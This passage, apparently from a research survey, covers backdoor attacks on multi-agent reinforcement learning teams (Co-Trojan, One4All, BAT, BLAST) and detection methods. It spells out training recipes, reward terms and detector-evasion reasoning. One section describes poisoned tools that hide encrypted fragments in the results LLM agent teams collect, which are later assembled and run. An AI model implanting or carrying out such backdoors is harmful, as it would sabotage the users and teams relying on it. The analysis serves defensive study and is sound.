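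The proof also does not use how the attackers divide E⊥, so it holds for any division, and it applies the limit B to every state, although the assumption limits only the average. A useful theorem would need an error that shrinks, for example as the number of training rounds grows, while the effect of the trigger stays large.

Averaging also dilutes the backdoor, because in practice honest agents contribute clean policies. The theorem assumes instead that every policy in the sum contains a fragment. Suppose that m of n agents are malicious and that their policies always choose the target action when the trigger is present, while honest policies never do. The averaged policy then chooses it with probability m/n, which is 20% for two attackers among ten. The proof doesn't cover repeated rounds of training and sharing, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

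### Co-Trojan on Atari games

The better evidence for Co-Trojan comes from the experiments. Gao and colleagues tested it in Breakout, where the implanted behaviour makes the paddle miss the ball, and in Seaquest, where it makes a submarine dive out of control. They used TrojDRL's stronger and weaker forms of poisoning, and a third form in which the attacker wants the policy to act badly but doesn't target a particular action.

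In both games and all three conditions, scores were much lower with the trigger than without it, and the curves resembled those of TrojDRL, in which a single attacker implants the whole backdoor. This suggests that averaging can combine the fragments, at least in two single-agent games. Gao and colleagues don't report how many agents took part or how many were malicious, so we can't tell from these results what share of the agents must be malicious for the attack to work.

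The experiments also did not include running a detector on the shared policies. They test only whether the assembled backdoor works, although the reason for dividing it is that each fragment should be harder to find. This reasoning is plausible. An honest participant might compare each incoming policy with its own before averaging, and the maze example suggests that half an obstacle would pass this check more easily than a whole one.

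### Teams of language-model agents

Dividing an attack into harmless-looking pieces has since reached teams of language models, in which a manager assigns parts of a task to other agents that call external tools, such as a search service or a file reader. *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) describes an attack that hides in the tools:

1. The manager splits the user's instruction among the other agents.
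2. Each agent works on its part and calls the tools that it needs, some of which the attacker has poisoned.
3. The first time an agent calls a poisoned tool, the tool adds an encrypted fragment to its normal result. It does this only once. The encryption uses the user's instruction, which ties the fragments to that task.
4. After the team has finished, the fragments are put together and the hidden program runs.

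Anyone who inspects a single tool result finds a useful answer with a short piece of unreadable text attached. The agents collect these fragments by calling the tools their task requires, so their ordinary work triggers the backdoor.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a working reconstruction of the attack in a team with a manager. The team ran with and without the attack on five language models and in two tool environments. The paper uses "backdoor" more broadly than research on game-playing policies does, since the trigger need not be in the model's weights. In MARNet, BAT and Co-Trojan, an attacker has to corrupt what a policy learns. Here the models can be clean, so replacing them all with trusted ones would not remove the attack if the team kept the same tools.

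## One backdoored member in an otherwise clean team

In BAT, the attacker's agent harmed the team even when its teammates were clean, so an attacker may not need to corrupt the whole team. Backdooring a single member takes less work and leaves no backdoor to find in the others. But the teammates may make up for the member that fails.

The evidence is mixed on how well teams compensate for a compromised member. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) hypothesizes that cooperation, which makes a team stronger than its members are separately, also makes it more vulnerable when one of them fails. In contrast, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents can learn to protect a teammate if an attacker interferes with only one agent at a time, for example by healing it or moving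 to guard it.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disabled one randomly chosen unit in StarCraft teams and found that how often the rest of the team still won depended heavily on the map. They compared ordinary QMIX teams with teams trained while an adversary kept some members from seeing or influencing the others.

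| Map | Units in the team | Ordinary team, all units | Ordinary team, one unit disabled | Robustly trained team, one unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 8 | 92.8% | 13.3% | 87.0% |
| MMM | 10 | 98.6% | 51.0% | 92.7% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 98.8% | 80.8% | 99.0% |

The two armies are identical on all these maps, so a team that loses a unit is outnumbered. An ordinary team then loses on the small maps, but on 1c3s5z it still wins four battles in five. The last column shows that teams can learn to compensate on all but the smallest map. In the robustly trained teams, a healthier marine advances to hold the front line when another is in danger. Lee and colleagues rarely saw this after standard training.

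An attacker who controls one agent can therefore easily sabotage a small team that is evenly matched with its opponent, but if the team has strength to spare, the agent has to do more than stop helping.

### One4All

Zheng, Li and colleagues published One4All, an early backdoor attack on a single team member, in *Computers & Security* in 2023. Yu, Yan and Liu describe a trigger based on distance. When the distance meets the attacker's condition, the backdoored agent performs a specified action that makes the team's task fail. According to Yu and colleagues in *BehaviorGuard*, the attacker implants this response by tampering with that agent's observations or rewards.

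Distances also occur in normal play, so a single observation may not look strange. But the trigger is instant and the harmful action follows immediately, so a detector has a better chance of connecting the two. Yu, Yan and Liu also object that the attack ignores how agents influence each other, so the rest of the team may overwhelm the effect of one bad member. This is plausible, but they did not compare One4All with their own attack.

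### Influence on teammates as a training signal

To keep teammates from compensating for the backdoored agent, an attacker can train it to make them play worse. This requires a measure of how much the agent affects them. Yu, Yan and Liu took the idea from *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), in which an attacker openly controls one member of a team. That attack is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and doesn't alter the victims' training.

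A common measure of influence is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about another's. Let a be the attacker's action at one step and bᵢ the action of teammate i at the next. For a given state and given current actions of the teammates,

I(a; bᵢ) = H(bᵢ) − H(bᵢ | a)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An attacker could try to maximise this quantity, but there is an easy way to do so that harms nobody. The teammates' policies are fixed and the attacker's is not, so the attacker can simply adapt to what the teammates already do. Its actions then predict theirs very well, which makes H(bᵢ | a) small and the mutual information large, although the teammates play as they always did.

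Li and colleagues therefore dropped H(bᵢ | a) and kept only the part that reflects the attacker's effect on the teammates, a step they call the unilateral influence filter. They also found that changing the teammates' actions arbitrarily was not enough, so they trained a second agent to choose a harmful target action for each teammate and rewarded the attacker for pushing the teammates towards those targets.

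The new attack was tested on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the attacker's robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine other robots joined the attacker's robot, but most of the group still gathered.

The attack beat the earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. On a StarCraft map where ten marines face eleven, some of the attacker's teammates arrived late at the battle and the team no longer concentrated its fire. When Li and colleagues restored the discarded part of the mutual information, the attack became weaker, and in a simulated running task it did worse than the method of Gleave and colleagues, which uses no measure of influence.

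### Retraining one agent among frozen teammates

Yu, Yan and Liu turned this idea into a backdoor in 2024. Fang and colleagues, including Yu, Yan and Liu, extended the work in BLAST, which first appeared in 2025 and then in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive Communications and Networking* in 2026. The two attacks share almost all of their procedure.

The attacker starts with a trained, clean team and freezes every member except one. As with a frozen opponent, this leaves the attacker with a single-agent problem. The procedure is:

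1. Copy the clean policy into the agent that will carry the backdoor.
2. In a small share of the training battles, make an enemy unit perform the trigger, a short sequence of moves at set distances from the agent.
3. Once the trigger is complete, replace the agent's reward for the next L steps. At all other times, give it the ordinary team reward.
4. Store battles with and without the trigger separately, and draw on both to update the agent. The teammates never change.

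The number L is the attack period. The replaced reward combines a harm term and an influence term:

rₜ = (1 − λ) harmₜ + λ changeₜ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the main experiments used 0.5. The attacker scales both terms to the range of the ordinary reward, so that the altered battles do not disturb what the agent has learned about normal play.

### The harm term

In the 2024 attack, the harm term is the team's own reward turned upside down:

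harmₜ = Rₘₐₓ + Rₘᵢₙ − Rₜ

If rewards range from 0 to 10, a step that would have earned 8 earns 2, and a step in which the team does no damage earns 10. This version keeps the reward within its usual range, whereas BAT flips its sign.

Because this reward is highest for a step without damage, the agent also gains by keeping the battle going without fighting for as long as the attack period lasts. Yu, Yan and Liu write that their agent makes the team lose quickly, but their reward, like BAT's, does not favour a quick loss.

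Fang and colleagues replaced the reversed reward with a target. They let the clean team play, let it also act at random to reach more situations, and recorded every step. From these records they took the step with the lowest team reward and used what each agent observed immediately afterwards as its "failure observation". The backdoored agent, number k, then earns more the closer its teammates' next observations come to these:

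harmₜ = − Σᵢ≠ₖ ‖ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − oᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ‖₂

Here ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what teammate i observes after the backdoored agent has acted. The agent now has a reason to move its teammates into bad situations, whereas the reversed reward is the same however the team comes to do less damage.

How Fang and colleagues choose the target is questionable. In their account of StarCraft's rewards, a team earns nothing when its last unit dies, but also nothing at any step when it does no damage, such as during the approach at the start of a battle. Many recorded steps therefore share the lowest reward, and the procedure has no rule for choosing among them. The observation chosen to represent failure may come from an uneventful moment. The attack could still work, because an observation from a quiet moment contains few enemies, and pulling teammates towards it would draw them out of the fight.

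### Measuring the influence term by rewinding the simulator

The influence term counts the teammates whose next action differs because of what the backdoored agent did:

changeₜ = number of teammates i with âᵢ,ₜ₊₁ ≠ aᵢ,ₜ₊₁

where âᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what teammate i does after the backdoored agent's actual move, and aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is what it would have done after the move of a clean agent. Only one of the two can happen in a normal battle, so the attacker plays the same step twice in the simulator:

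1. Save the state of the game and the memory of every agent's recurrent network.
2. Let the backdoored agent make the move that the clean policy would choose, while the teammates make their own moves. Note what each teammate would do next.
3. Return the game and the networks' memories to the saved point.
4. Let the backdoored agent make the move that its new policy chooses, while the teammates repeat exactly the same moves. Note again what each teammate would do next.
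5. Count the teammates whose two answers differ.

Restoring the networks' memories matters because they would otherwise include a step that never took place, and that alone could change the teammates' outputs.

This measure is simpler than the earlier one because the attacker has the teammates' policies and can run them. Li and colleagues' attacker did not know the policies and had to train a network to predict the teammates' actions. Only the backdoored agent's move differs between the two versions, so the count can't include the teammates' influence on that agent.

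The count has two weaknesses. It treats every change alike, so a teammate that switches from a good move to a better one adds as much as a teammate that walks into enemy fire. The comparison at each step also starts from the situation the agent has already created, so if the agent has spent ten steps misleading a teammate, only the effect of its latest move counts.

The second run of a step happens only during the attack period of triggered battles, so it adds little computation. On 8m, with battles of about 30 steps and 5% of them triggered, it adds roughly 3% to the number of simulated steps.

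### Results on StarCraft

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against VDN, QMIX and MAPPO on three StarCraft maps. On 8m and 3m, they triggered the backdoor in 5% of training battles and set the attack period to 20 steps. On 2s3z, they used 2% and 40 steps. The table's last column gives the reward lost per battle when the trigger is absent.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins, no trigger | Backdoored team wins, trigger shown | Attack success rate | Loss of clean reward |
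|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% | 1.6% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 3.7% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% | 2.3% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.5% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% | 2.0% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% | 1.7% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 3.8% |
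| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% | 2.8% |

MAPPO teams were the hardest to attack on every map. Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is somewhat more robust but don't explain why. The cause may be the retraining rather than the teammates. Their procedure learns repeatedly from stored battles, which suits VDN and QMIX, whereas PPO learns best from battles that its current policy has just played. Putting an agent retrained with VDN into a MAPPO team would help separate the two explanations.

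Clean reward fell by at most 3.8%, but this understates the harm to normal play. SMAC also rewards damage in lost battles, so a team can lose more often while its reward hardly changes. On 2s3z with MAPPO, reward fell by 2.8%, but the share of battles the team failed to win rose from 2.1% to 9.2%. A user who tracked win rates over a few hundred battles could notice the change if they knew the clean team's rate.

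The table has no results for a clean team that sees the trigger. This matters less here than in BACKDOORL. The trigger is an enemy stepping back and forth for five steps at the edge of its opponents' sight, and while it does this it is not fighting, so the trigger should help a clean team if it has any effect.

BLAST improved on the 2024 attack, whose success rates on 8m were 91.6% with VDN and 90.7% with QMIX. The loss of win rate in normal play also fell, from 3.7% to 2.0% with VDN and from 3.9% to 3.4% with QMIX. Both papers report a "clean performance variance rate", but the 2024 figure is a loss of win rate and the BLAST figure is a loss of reward, so the 3.7% and 1.6% reported for VDN are not directly comparable.

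### What each term contributes

Both teams of researchers varied λ on the 8m map. Fang and colleagues did so with VDN. With only the harm term (λ = 0) the attack success rate was 84.4%, with equal weights (λ = 0.5) it was 96.7%, and with only the influence term (λ = 1) it was 16.4%. They also tried 0.25 and 0.75, and neither did as well as 0.5. Yu, Yan and Liu published the full set of results for the 2024 attack:

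| λ | VDN, attack success rate | VDN, loss of clean win rate | QMIX, attack success rate | QMIX, loss of clean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 3.8% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 4.8% | 82.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 90.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 2.7% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 1.7% | 11.2% | 1.8% |

The harm term accounts for most of the attack's effect on the team's win rate. Without it, an agent that only tries to change its teammates' actions leaves the team winning about 80% of its battles in BLAST and 83% to 86% in the 2024 attack. Changing teammates' actions evidently isn't enough to make the team lose, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' reason for choosing harmful targets.

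The low figures at λ = 1 may also mean the agent learned little. It starts as a copy of the clean policy, and if most of its moves don't change any teammate's next action, the influence term gives it little to learn from, so it would keep playing much as before. The small loss in normal play at λ = 1 fits this explanation, as does the high win rate, since a QMIX team on this map wins only 13.3% of battles when one marine is missing.

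Adding the influence term to the harm term still helps. At equal weights, it raises the success rate by about 12 percentage points with VDN in both papers and by 22 points with QMIX. BLAST's VDN team wins about 15% of triggered battles without the influence term and 3% with it. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.8, the losses in normal play vary by about two points with no clear pattern, so differences of that size are probably due to chance.

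Fang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 2% to 20%. Higher rates made the attack stronger but normal play worse, so they chose 5% as a compromise. They didn't vary the length of the attack period, which may matter more. In a battle that Yu, Yan and Liu recorded on 8m, the attack period ran from step 11 to step 30. A clean team finished the same battle in about 31 steps, so the attack period covered nearly all of the fighting. With a period of five steps, the team might well recover.

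### How the team loses

The recordings from 8m are similar in both papers. An enemy unit performs the trigger, and the backdoored marine then walks away from the main battle but stays where its teammates can see it. Some of them follow, or stop shooting and start moving. In the 2024 recording, two of the seven teammates do this. The others face the enemy with fewer guns, and all of them die before the backdoored marine does.

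The influence term should lead the marine to stay in sight of its teammates, because the marine can affect what a teammate observes only from inside that teammate's sight radius. The marine's late death also fits the harm term, which rewards steps in which the enemy takes no damage and therefore rewards staying out of the fight.

In a normal battle, the teammates concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. During the attack period, they spread their shots over several enemies, shoot less and move more. Before the trigger, their actions are the same as in a normal battle.

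A simplified example shows why marines take more damage when they spread their fire. Suppose that eight marines face eight enemies, each unit lands one shot per round, an enemy dies after eight shots, and no marines die. If all the marines shoot at the same enemy, one enemy dies each round, and the enemies fire 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 shots before the last one dies. If each marine shoots at a different enemy, all the enemies survive until the eighth round and fire 64 shots, nearly twice as many, although the marines do the same damage in both cases.

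### How much one missing unit would explain

Fang and colleagues describe the result as leverage, meaning that one agent brings down a whole team through its influence on the others. If they are right, the attack should do more harm than losing the agent would. Lee and colleagues' test is a rough yardstick, since it used the same three maps and QMIX.

An ordinary QMIX team with one unit disabled won no battles on 3m or 2s3z, and BLAST's QMIX teams won 0.0% and 1.9% respectively. These maps cannot be used to measure leverage, because losing one unit already loses the battle. The perfect success rate on 3m is what one would expect if a marine merely stopped fighting.

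On 8m, a team with one marine disabled still won 13.3% of battles, compared with 4.6% for a team attacked with BLAST's trigger. The teams came from different training runs, so the gap is only approximate. Still, the larger loss is more impressive because the backdoored marine fights normally until the trigger. Together with the gain from the influence term in the λ experiments, this is reasonable evidence that misleading the teammates does some harm beyond the loss of one marine, though probably much less than losing the marine does.

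The comparison is less favourable to BLAST on returns. On 8m with QMIX, BLAST's trigger reduced the team's reward by 51%, from 19.73 to 9.67. On the same map, BAT's backdoored agent reduced it by 52% among clean teammates, although its training had no term for influence on particular teammates. BAT's agent had until the end of the battle to lower the reward and BLAST's had 20 steps, but these periods are probably of similar length on this map.

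A clearer test would use a map on which the team can still win without one member. With one unit disabled, an ordinary QMIX team still wins 51.0% of battles on MMM and 80.8% on 1c3s5z. If a single backdoored unit brought those rates close to zero, the cause would have to be its influence on the other units.

The Pursuit experiments used eight pursuers against ten evaders, and an evader performed the trigger. Here too, the average reward with the trigger fell during retraining, while the reward without it returned to its original level. Pursuit records a separate reward for each agent, so Fang and colleagues could see that the clean pursuers earned less during the 40-step attack period than in an otherwise identical game. Most did not recover immediately afterward because they were out of position and needed time to reach the remaining evaders.

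This is direct evidence that clean teammates do worse and that the harm continues after the misbehaviour stops. But pursuers earn the main reward only when they fully surround an evader, so they would also earn less if one pursuer stopped taking part. A control game with an idle pursuer would show how much of the loss comes from teammates being misled.

### Teammates that never adapt

The backdoored agent learns to mislead a particular set of teammates, whose policies stay fixed throughout its training and the tests. Fang and colleagues did not test it with teammates trained separately or with another algorithm. The harm and influence terms both depend on how these teammates respond, so the effect may be weaker with others.

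Teammates trained to cope with a disabled or hostile member should be harder to mislead. Lee and colleagues' robustly trained teams won 87.0% of battles on 8m with one marine disabled. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes training teams to cope with a member that may turn against them. When an adversary controlled one agent, the most robust of these teams still concentrated their fire, and a healthy unit moved forward to shield two damaged ones as they retreated. A backdoored agent would face a much harder task in such a team, but its attacker could retrain it against those teammates, so the outcome is uncertain until somebody tests a retrained agent in a robust team.

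The backdoored agent also runs a different network from its teammates, which all use the same clean policy. This would not seem odd in a team whose members come from different users. But a user who ordered identical units from one contractor could compare their parameters and find the one that differs, without knowing anything about the trigger.

### What the attacker needs

To measure the influence term, the attacker needs copies of the teammates' policies and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues rejected a similar comparison for BAT partly because of these requirements. They apply only during training, so an attacker with a good simulator can train the agent there and use it elsewhere. If the task cannot be simulated accurately, the attacker would have to estimate the influence, as Li and colleagues did with a network that predicts the teammates' actions.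 They also trained their attack in simulation, but then ran it on real robots.

An attacker without a rewindable simulator could also omit the influence term. With VDN on 8m, that would lower the success rate modestly, from 96.7% to 84.4%.

Besides placing the backdoored agent in the team, the attacker must control an enemy unit once the team is in use. In a battle game this is easy, because the attacker can play for the other side. Fang and colleagues also mention connected self-driving cars, where the attacker would have to drive another vehicle through a set sequence of positions relative to the backdoored car. In their StarCraft tests, they took over whichever enemy unit was already in position, so the reported success rates don't show how often an attacker with one particular unit would get the chance to trigger the backdoor.

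## Why observation statistics miss behavioural triggers

A user who suspects a backdoor, but has no idea what the trigger might be, can still record games and summarise them. Action frequencies, average returns and clusters of network activations are all observation statistics of this kind. They have a fair chance against a patch of pixels that never appears in normal play. Behavioural triggers mostly escape them, for three reasons:

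- Each frame of the trigger also occurs in normal play, so only the order is unusual.
- The trigger is rare, so it hardly moves an average.
- The misbehaviour comes after the trigger, so no single sample contains both.

### Ordinary frames in an unusual order

TrojDRL's patch is visible in a single frame, unlike a pause or the StarCraft trigger in BLAST, whose positions are all common in normal battles.

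Let P be the probability of observations in normal play, and let the trigger be the sequence o₁, o₂, …, oₙ. A detector that examines one frame at a time looks for some oᵢ with P(oᵢ) close to zero. An in-distribution trigger has no such observation, but the probability of the whole sequence, P(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ), is small. To estimate that probability, the defender has to count or model sequences, whose number grows exponentially with length. A game with six actions has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible four-step sequences of moves and about 1.7 million eight-step ones.

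This reason doesn't apply to every attack on teams. BAT's training favours signals that make individual observations look strange, and one of MARNet's two kinds of trigger never occurs in normal play.

### One trigger in a thousand steps

Suppose an opponent normally plays a no-op on 15% of its steps, independently at each step, and a match lasts 1,000 steps. The expected number of no-ops is 150, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11.

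Now the attacker inserts one trigger of four no-ops. Those four steps are certain to be no-ops, so the expected count rises to 996 × 0.15 + 4 = 153.4. The increase is 0.3 standard deviations, far too small to notice in one match.

Counting runs of four no-ops is more informative, but these runs also occur by chance. A run can start at 997 places, so a normal match contains 997 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.5 of them on average. The runs cluster, because a pause of five steps contains two runs of four, and about a third of normal matches contain at least one. A single run is therefore weak evidence of a trigger.

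A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has to check all 1,296 sequences. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the defender can flag a sequence only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 1,296, or about 0.00004. The opponent would have to pause about six separate times in one match to produce a p-value that low.

More matches help the defender if the attacker triggers the backdoor once in each, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of matches and the noise only with its square root. The plain count of no-ops reaches three standard deviations after about 100 matches, while the count of pauses stands out after about 20, even among 1,296 candidates. Both figures assume that the defender knows the normal rates exactly. More matches don't help if the attacker saves the trigger for one important match.

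### Correlated steps and continuous actions

Real players don't choose each action independently. Suppose the opponent still plays 15% no-ops overall, but follows a no-op with another 60% of the time. A normal match then contains 997 × 0.15 × 0.6³ ≈ 32 runs of four no-ops, and the standard deviation of the no-op count rises from 11 to about 20, so one extra pause doesn't stand out.

Correlation between successive actions can also make a trigger easier to detect. If a no-op follows another only 5% of the time, a run of four occurs by chance about once in 50 matches, so even one such run would stand out. The defender therefore needs to know how often actions follow each other in normal play, which a table of action frequencies doesn't show.

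Steps appear to be strongly correlated in practice. In the Surround tests by Liu and colleagues, SCAB's victims gave the implanted response unprompted at rates of 0.7% for four no-ops and 0.09% for eight. If steps were independent, the second rate would be the square of the first, about 0.005%, but the measured rate is 18 times higher. The two rates come from separately trained victims, so the comparison is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

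With continuous actions, the defender must group similar values before counting them, because the same action almost never occurs twice. Liu and colleagues also tested SCAB in Simple Push, a two-player game in which an action consists of five numbers between 0 and 1. The trigger was four actions of all zeros, and a response counted as correct if every number was within 0.01 of its target. If the defender divides each number into ten intervals, a single step has 100,000 possible values and a four-step sequence has 10²⁰, which is too many for a frequency table to cover.

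The defender can instead guess what kind of movement matters. For example, total movement per step is a single number, and four steps near zero would show up in it. But it would miss a bent arm, which Wang and colleagues also used successfully as a trigger.

### SCAB's training curves

Developers usually check training by looking at a few totals, such as the loss, the reward and the length of an episode. Liu and colleagues argue that SCAB leaves these looking normal, and their plots for Pong with an LSTM and a poisoning rate of 3% support this. They also published figures for victims with a CNN at a rate of 1%, with 95% confidence intervals:

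| Game | Episode length, clean | Episode length, attacked | Return, clean | Return, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5,177 ± 231 | 5,241 ± 264 | 19.3 ± 0.2 | 19.5 ± 0.1 |
| Boxing | 541 ± 67 | 527 ± 89 | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 90.1 ± 0.9 |
| Surround | 1,241 ± 77 | 1,837 ± 95 | 9.3 ± 0.2 | 9.2 ± 0.2 |

The paper's claim of no noticeable differences in these metrics is fair for Pong and Boxing, but not for Surround, where attacked games lasted 48% longer and the policy loss was about half its clean size. A developer with a clean run to compare would notice both differences.

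The curves also stop matching at higher poisoning rates. In Pong with a CNN, the average return during training was 19.4 with no attack, 19.3 at 1% poisoning, 18.9 at 2% and 15.8 at 3%. The trigger success rate was almost the same at 1% (33.4%) as at 3% (34.4%), so an attacker satisfied with about one activation in three could use 1% and barely change the return.

The attack is least stealthy in Simple Push. At a rate of 3%, the victim's return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7, so anyone who knew what a clean policy should score could detect the attack from average return alone.

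Liu and colleagues conclude that a user would struggle to find the backdoor by analysing actions, because the response occurred without the trigger at rates of 0.7% and 0.09% and the distribution of actions was close to a normal player's. The response does depend on the trigger, which produced it 83.2% of the time in Surround. But Liu and colleagues don't report how often a clean player happens to make the same moves, so nobody can tell whether 0.7% is normal for this game or several times too high.

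### The delay between trigger and misbehaviour

In TrojDRL, the patch and the target action belong to the same time step, so a detector that looks at one observation and one action has both in front of it. BLAST separates them. On the 8m map, the agent starts to misbehave once the trigger is complete and goes on for 20 steps:

| Part of the battle | What the agent observes | What the agent does |
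|---|---|---|
| The trigger's five steps | Ordinary positions in an unusual order | Plays normally |
| The next 20 steps | An ordinary battle | Plays badly |
| All other steps | An ordinary battle | Plays normally |

In the second row, a sample shows only a poor move in an ordinary situation, and honest policies make poor moves too. A detector needs a window of six consecutive steps to cover the whole trigger and the first harmful action, and 25 steps to cover the whole attack.

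SCAB's delay is shorter, and the victim's ten-frame input still contains the trigger when the response begins. A detector that examined the full stack of frames would have a better chance of finding the trigger.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures against BLAST

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against two detectors that researchers had developed for image classifiers.

Activation clustering assumes that a backdoored classifier reaches the same output in two ways. Some images get the label "stop sign" because they show one, and others because they contain the patch. The defender groups the samples by output, reduces the activations of the network's last hidden layer to a few dimensions and splits each group into two clusters. If the network processes poisoned samples differently from clean ones, the poisoned samples should form their own cluster.

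Spectral signatures look for outliers in the same activations. Within each group, the defender computes the mean activation r̄ and the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each sample x, with activations r(x), then gets the score

((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

Poisoned samples should have the highest scores, provided that the trigger shifts the activations far enough to dominate the variation.

Fang and colleagues ran a backdoored VDN policy on the 8m map and collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones. They divided the samples into six sets by action, reduced the activations to three dimensions and looked for two clusters in each set. The clusters did not separate poisoned samples from clean ones, and both kinds had roughly the same distribution of outlier scores. They attribute this to the delay between trigger and attack, and describe detecting anomalies in sequences as an open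 challenge.

The delay is a plausible cause, but at least two other features of the test would defeat these detectors. One is that only 3.3% of the samples are poisoned. If a share ε of the samples has its activations shifted by Δ, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in that direction, or about 0.03‖Δ‖² for ε = 0.033. Assuming that normal play varies little along the shift, the shift becomes the main direction of variation only if it is more than five times the standard deviation of normal play in its most variable direction.

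The detectors also miss behavioural triggers because they group activations by action. The policy computes its action values directly from the layer that the detectors examined, so a harmful step west and a sensible step west can have nearly identical activations there, and both fall in the same group.

The trace that keeps the agent misbehaving has to be in the memory of its recurrent network, which neither detector examined. Fang and colleagues mention a classifier by Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) that uses neuron activations to detect in-distribution triggers, but they did not try it. They also did not run their two detectors on a backdoor that responds immediately in the same game, which would have shown how much the delay matters.

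### A trigger that the victim can recognise

The argument so far has a weakness. If the victim changes its behaviour after the trigger, its network must compute some function of its observations that distinguishes triggered games from normal ones. The recorded observations therefore contain the information needed to detect the trigger, though a defender may not be able to extract it.

BAT gives practical support for this. Chen and colleagues train their signals on a random network distillation score, which measures how unusual an observation looks. A defender with normal games could compute this score too, so this attacker is training the trigger to stand out on a measure the defender can use.

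The average score in triggered games was only slightly higher than in normal games, though, by less than 0.25 on every map. The average for triggered games includes steps after the team has begun to fail, so part of the difference probably reflects the failure rather than the signal. Chen and colleagues did not publish how much the score varies between normal games, which a defender would need to know to set an alarm.

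Fang and colleagues don't report how often normal play produces BLAST's trigger by chance, which determines whether counting sequences could detect the trigger, but their win rates give a rough upper bound. With VDN on 8m, the backdoored team's win rate without the trigger was 1.9 points below the clean team's, and it lost nearly every battle in which the attacker showed the trigger. If accidental triggers caused the entire gap, they would occur in about 2% of battles. The true rate is probably much lower against the game's scripted enemies, which advance and rarely step back twice, and higher against human players who do so more often.

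### Detectors that model sequences or hold clean data

The counter-argument helps a defender who has a record of normal play and a model that takes order into account, as *PolicyGuard* does. The defender lets the suspect policy play in an environment known to be clean, and an LSTM turns each game into a series of internal states. A Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these states and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The uncertainty is low for steps that resemble the recorded games and high for unfamiliar ones. To score a step before the match is over, the detector splices the latest moves into the recorded games and averages the uncertainty over the resulting games.

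This method needs no clean policy because it compares the suspect policy with its own play without the trigger. The average AUROC was 0.859 against triggers performed by another agent. AUROC is the probability that a triggered step gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A score of 0.859 is good, but it is less useful when triggers are rare. If the scores of normal and triggered steps follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps catches only about a fifth of the triggered ones. In a 1,000-step match with 20 triggered steps, that threshold would raise about ten false alarms and catch about four triggered steps. The method also assumes that normal steps during deployment resemble those in the recorded games, so an honest opponent with an unfamiliar style could cause false alarms.

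Yu and colleagues take a different route in BehaviorGuard. At each step t, their detector compares the probability pₖ that the policy gives to each action k with the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ from clean games:

driftₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

This statistic ignores the order of the observations, yet backdoored policies reportedly drift even when no trigger appears. In Sumo, a clean policy's drift scores were widely spread, while a BACKDOORL policy's were unusually concentrated. If that holds in general, a defender could find a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

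The Sumo result calls for caution because BACKDOORL trains its victim to imitate recorded games, and imitation alone might make a policy's choices more uniform. Cloning a clean policy without adding a backdoor would show how much of the difference comes from imitation. Detecting drift when no trigger is present also requires a clean policy's games for comparison, which a user who bought the suspect policy usually lacks.

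The counter-argument does not help a defender who tracks only average returns or action frequencies, or who clusters activations one sample at a time, because the information about order is lost before these methods begin.

### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Liu and colleagues write that backdoors remain nearly undetectable until the trigger appears, citing *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The proofs in that paper are strong, but they cover very little of what happens in multi-agent games.

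One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The attacker adds a check to a classifier. The check reads part of the input as a message and part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the classifier misbehaves, though a user who examines the network itself may still find the check.

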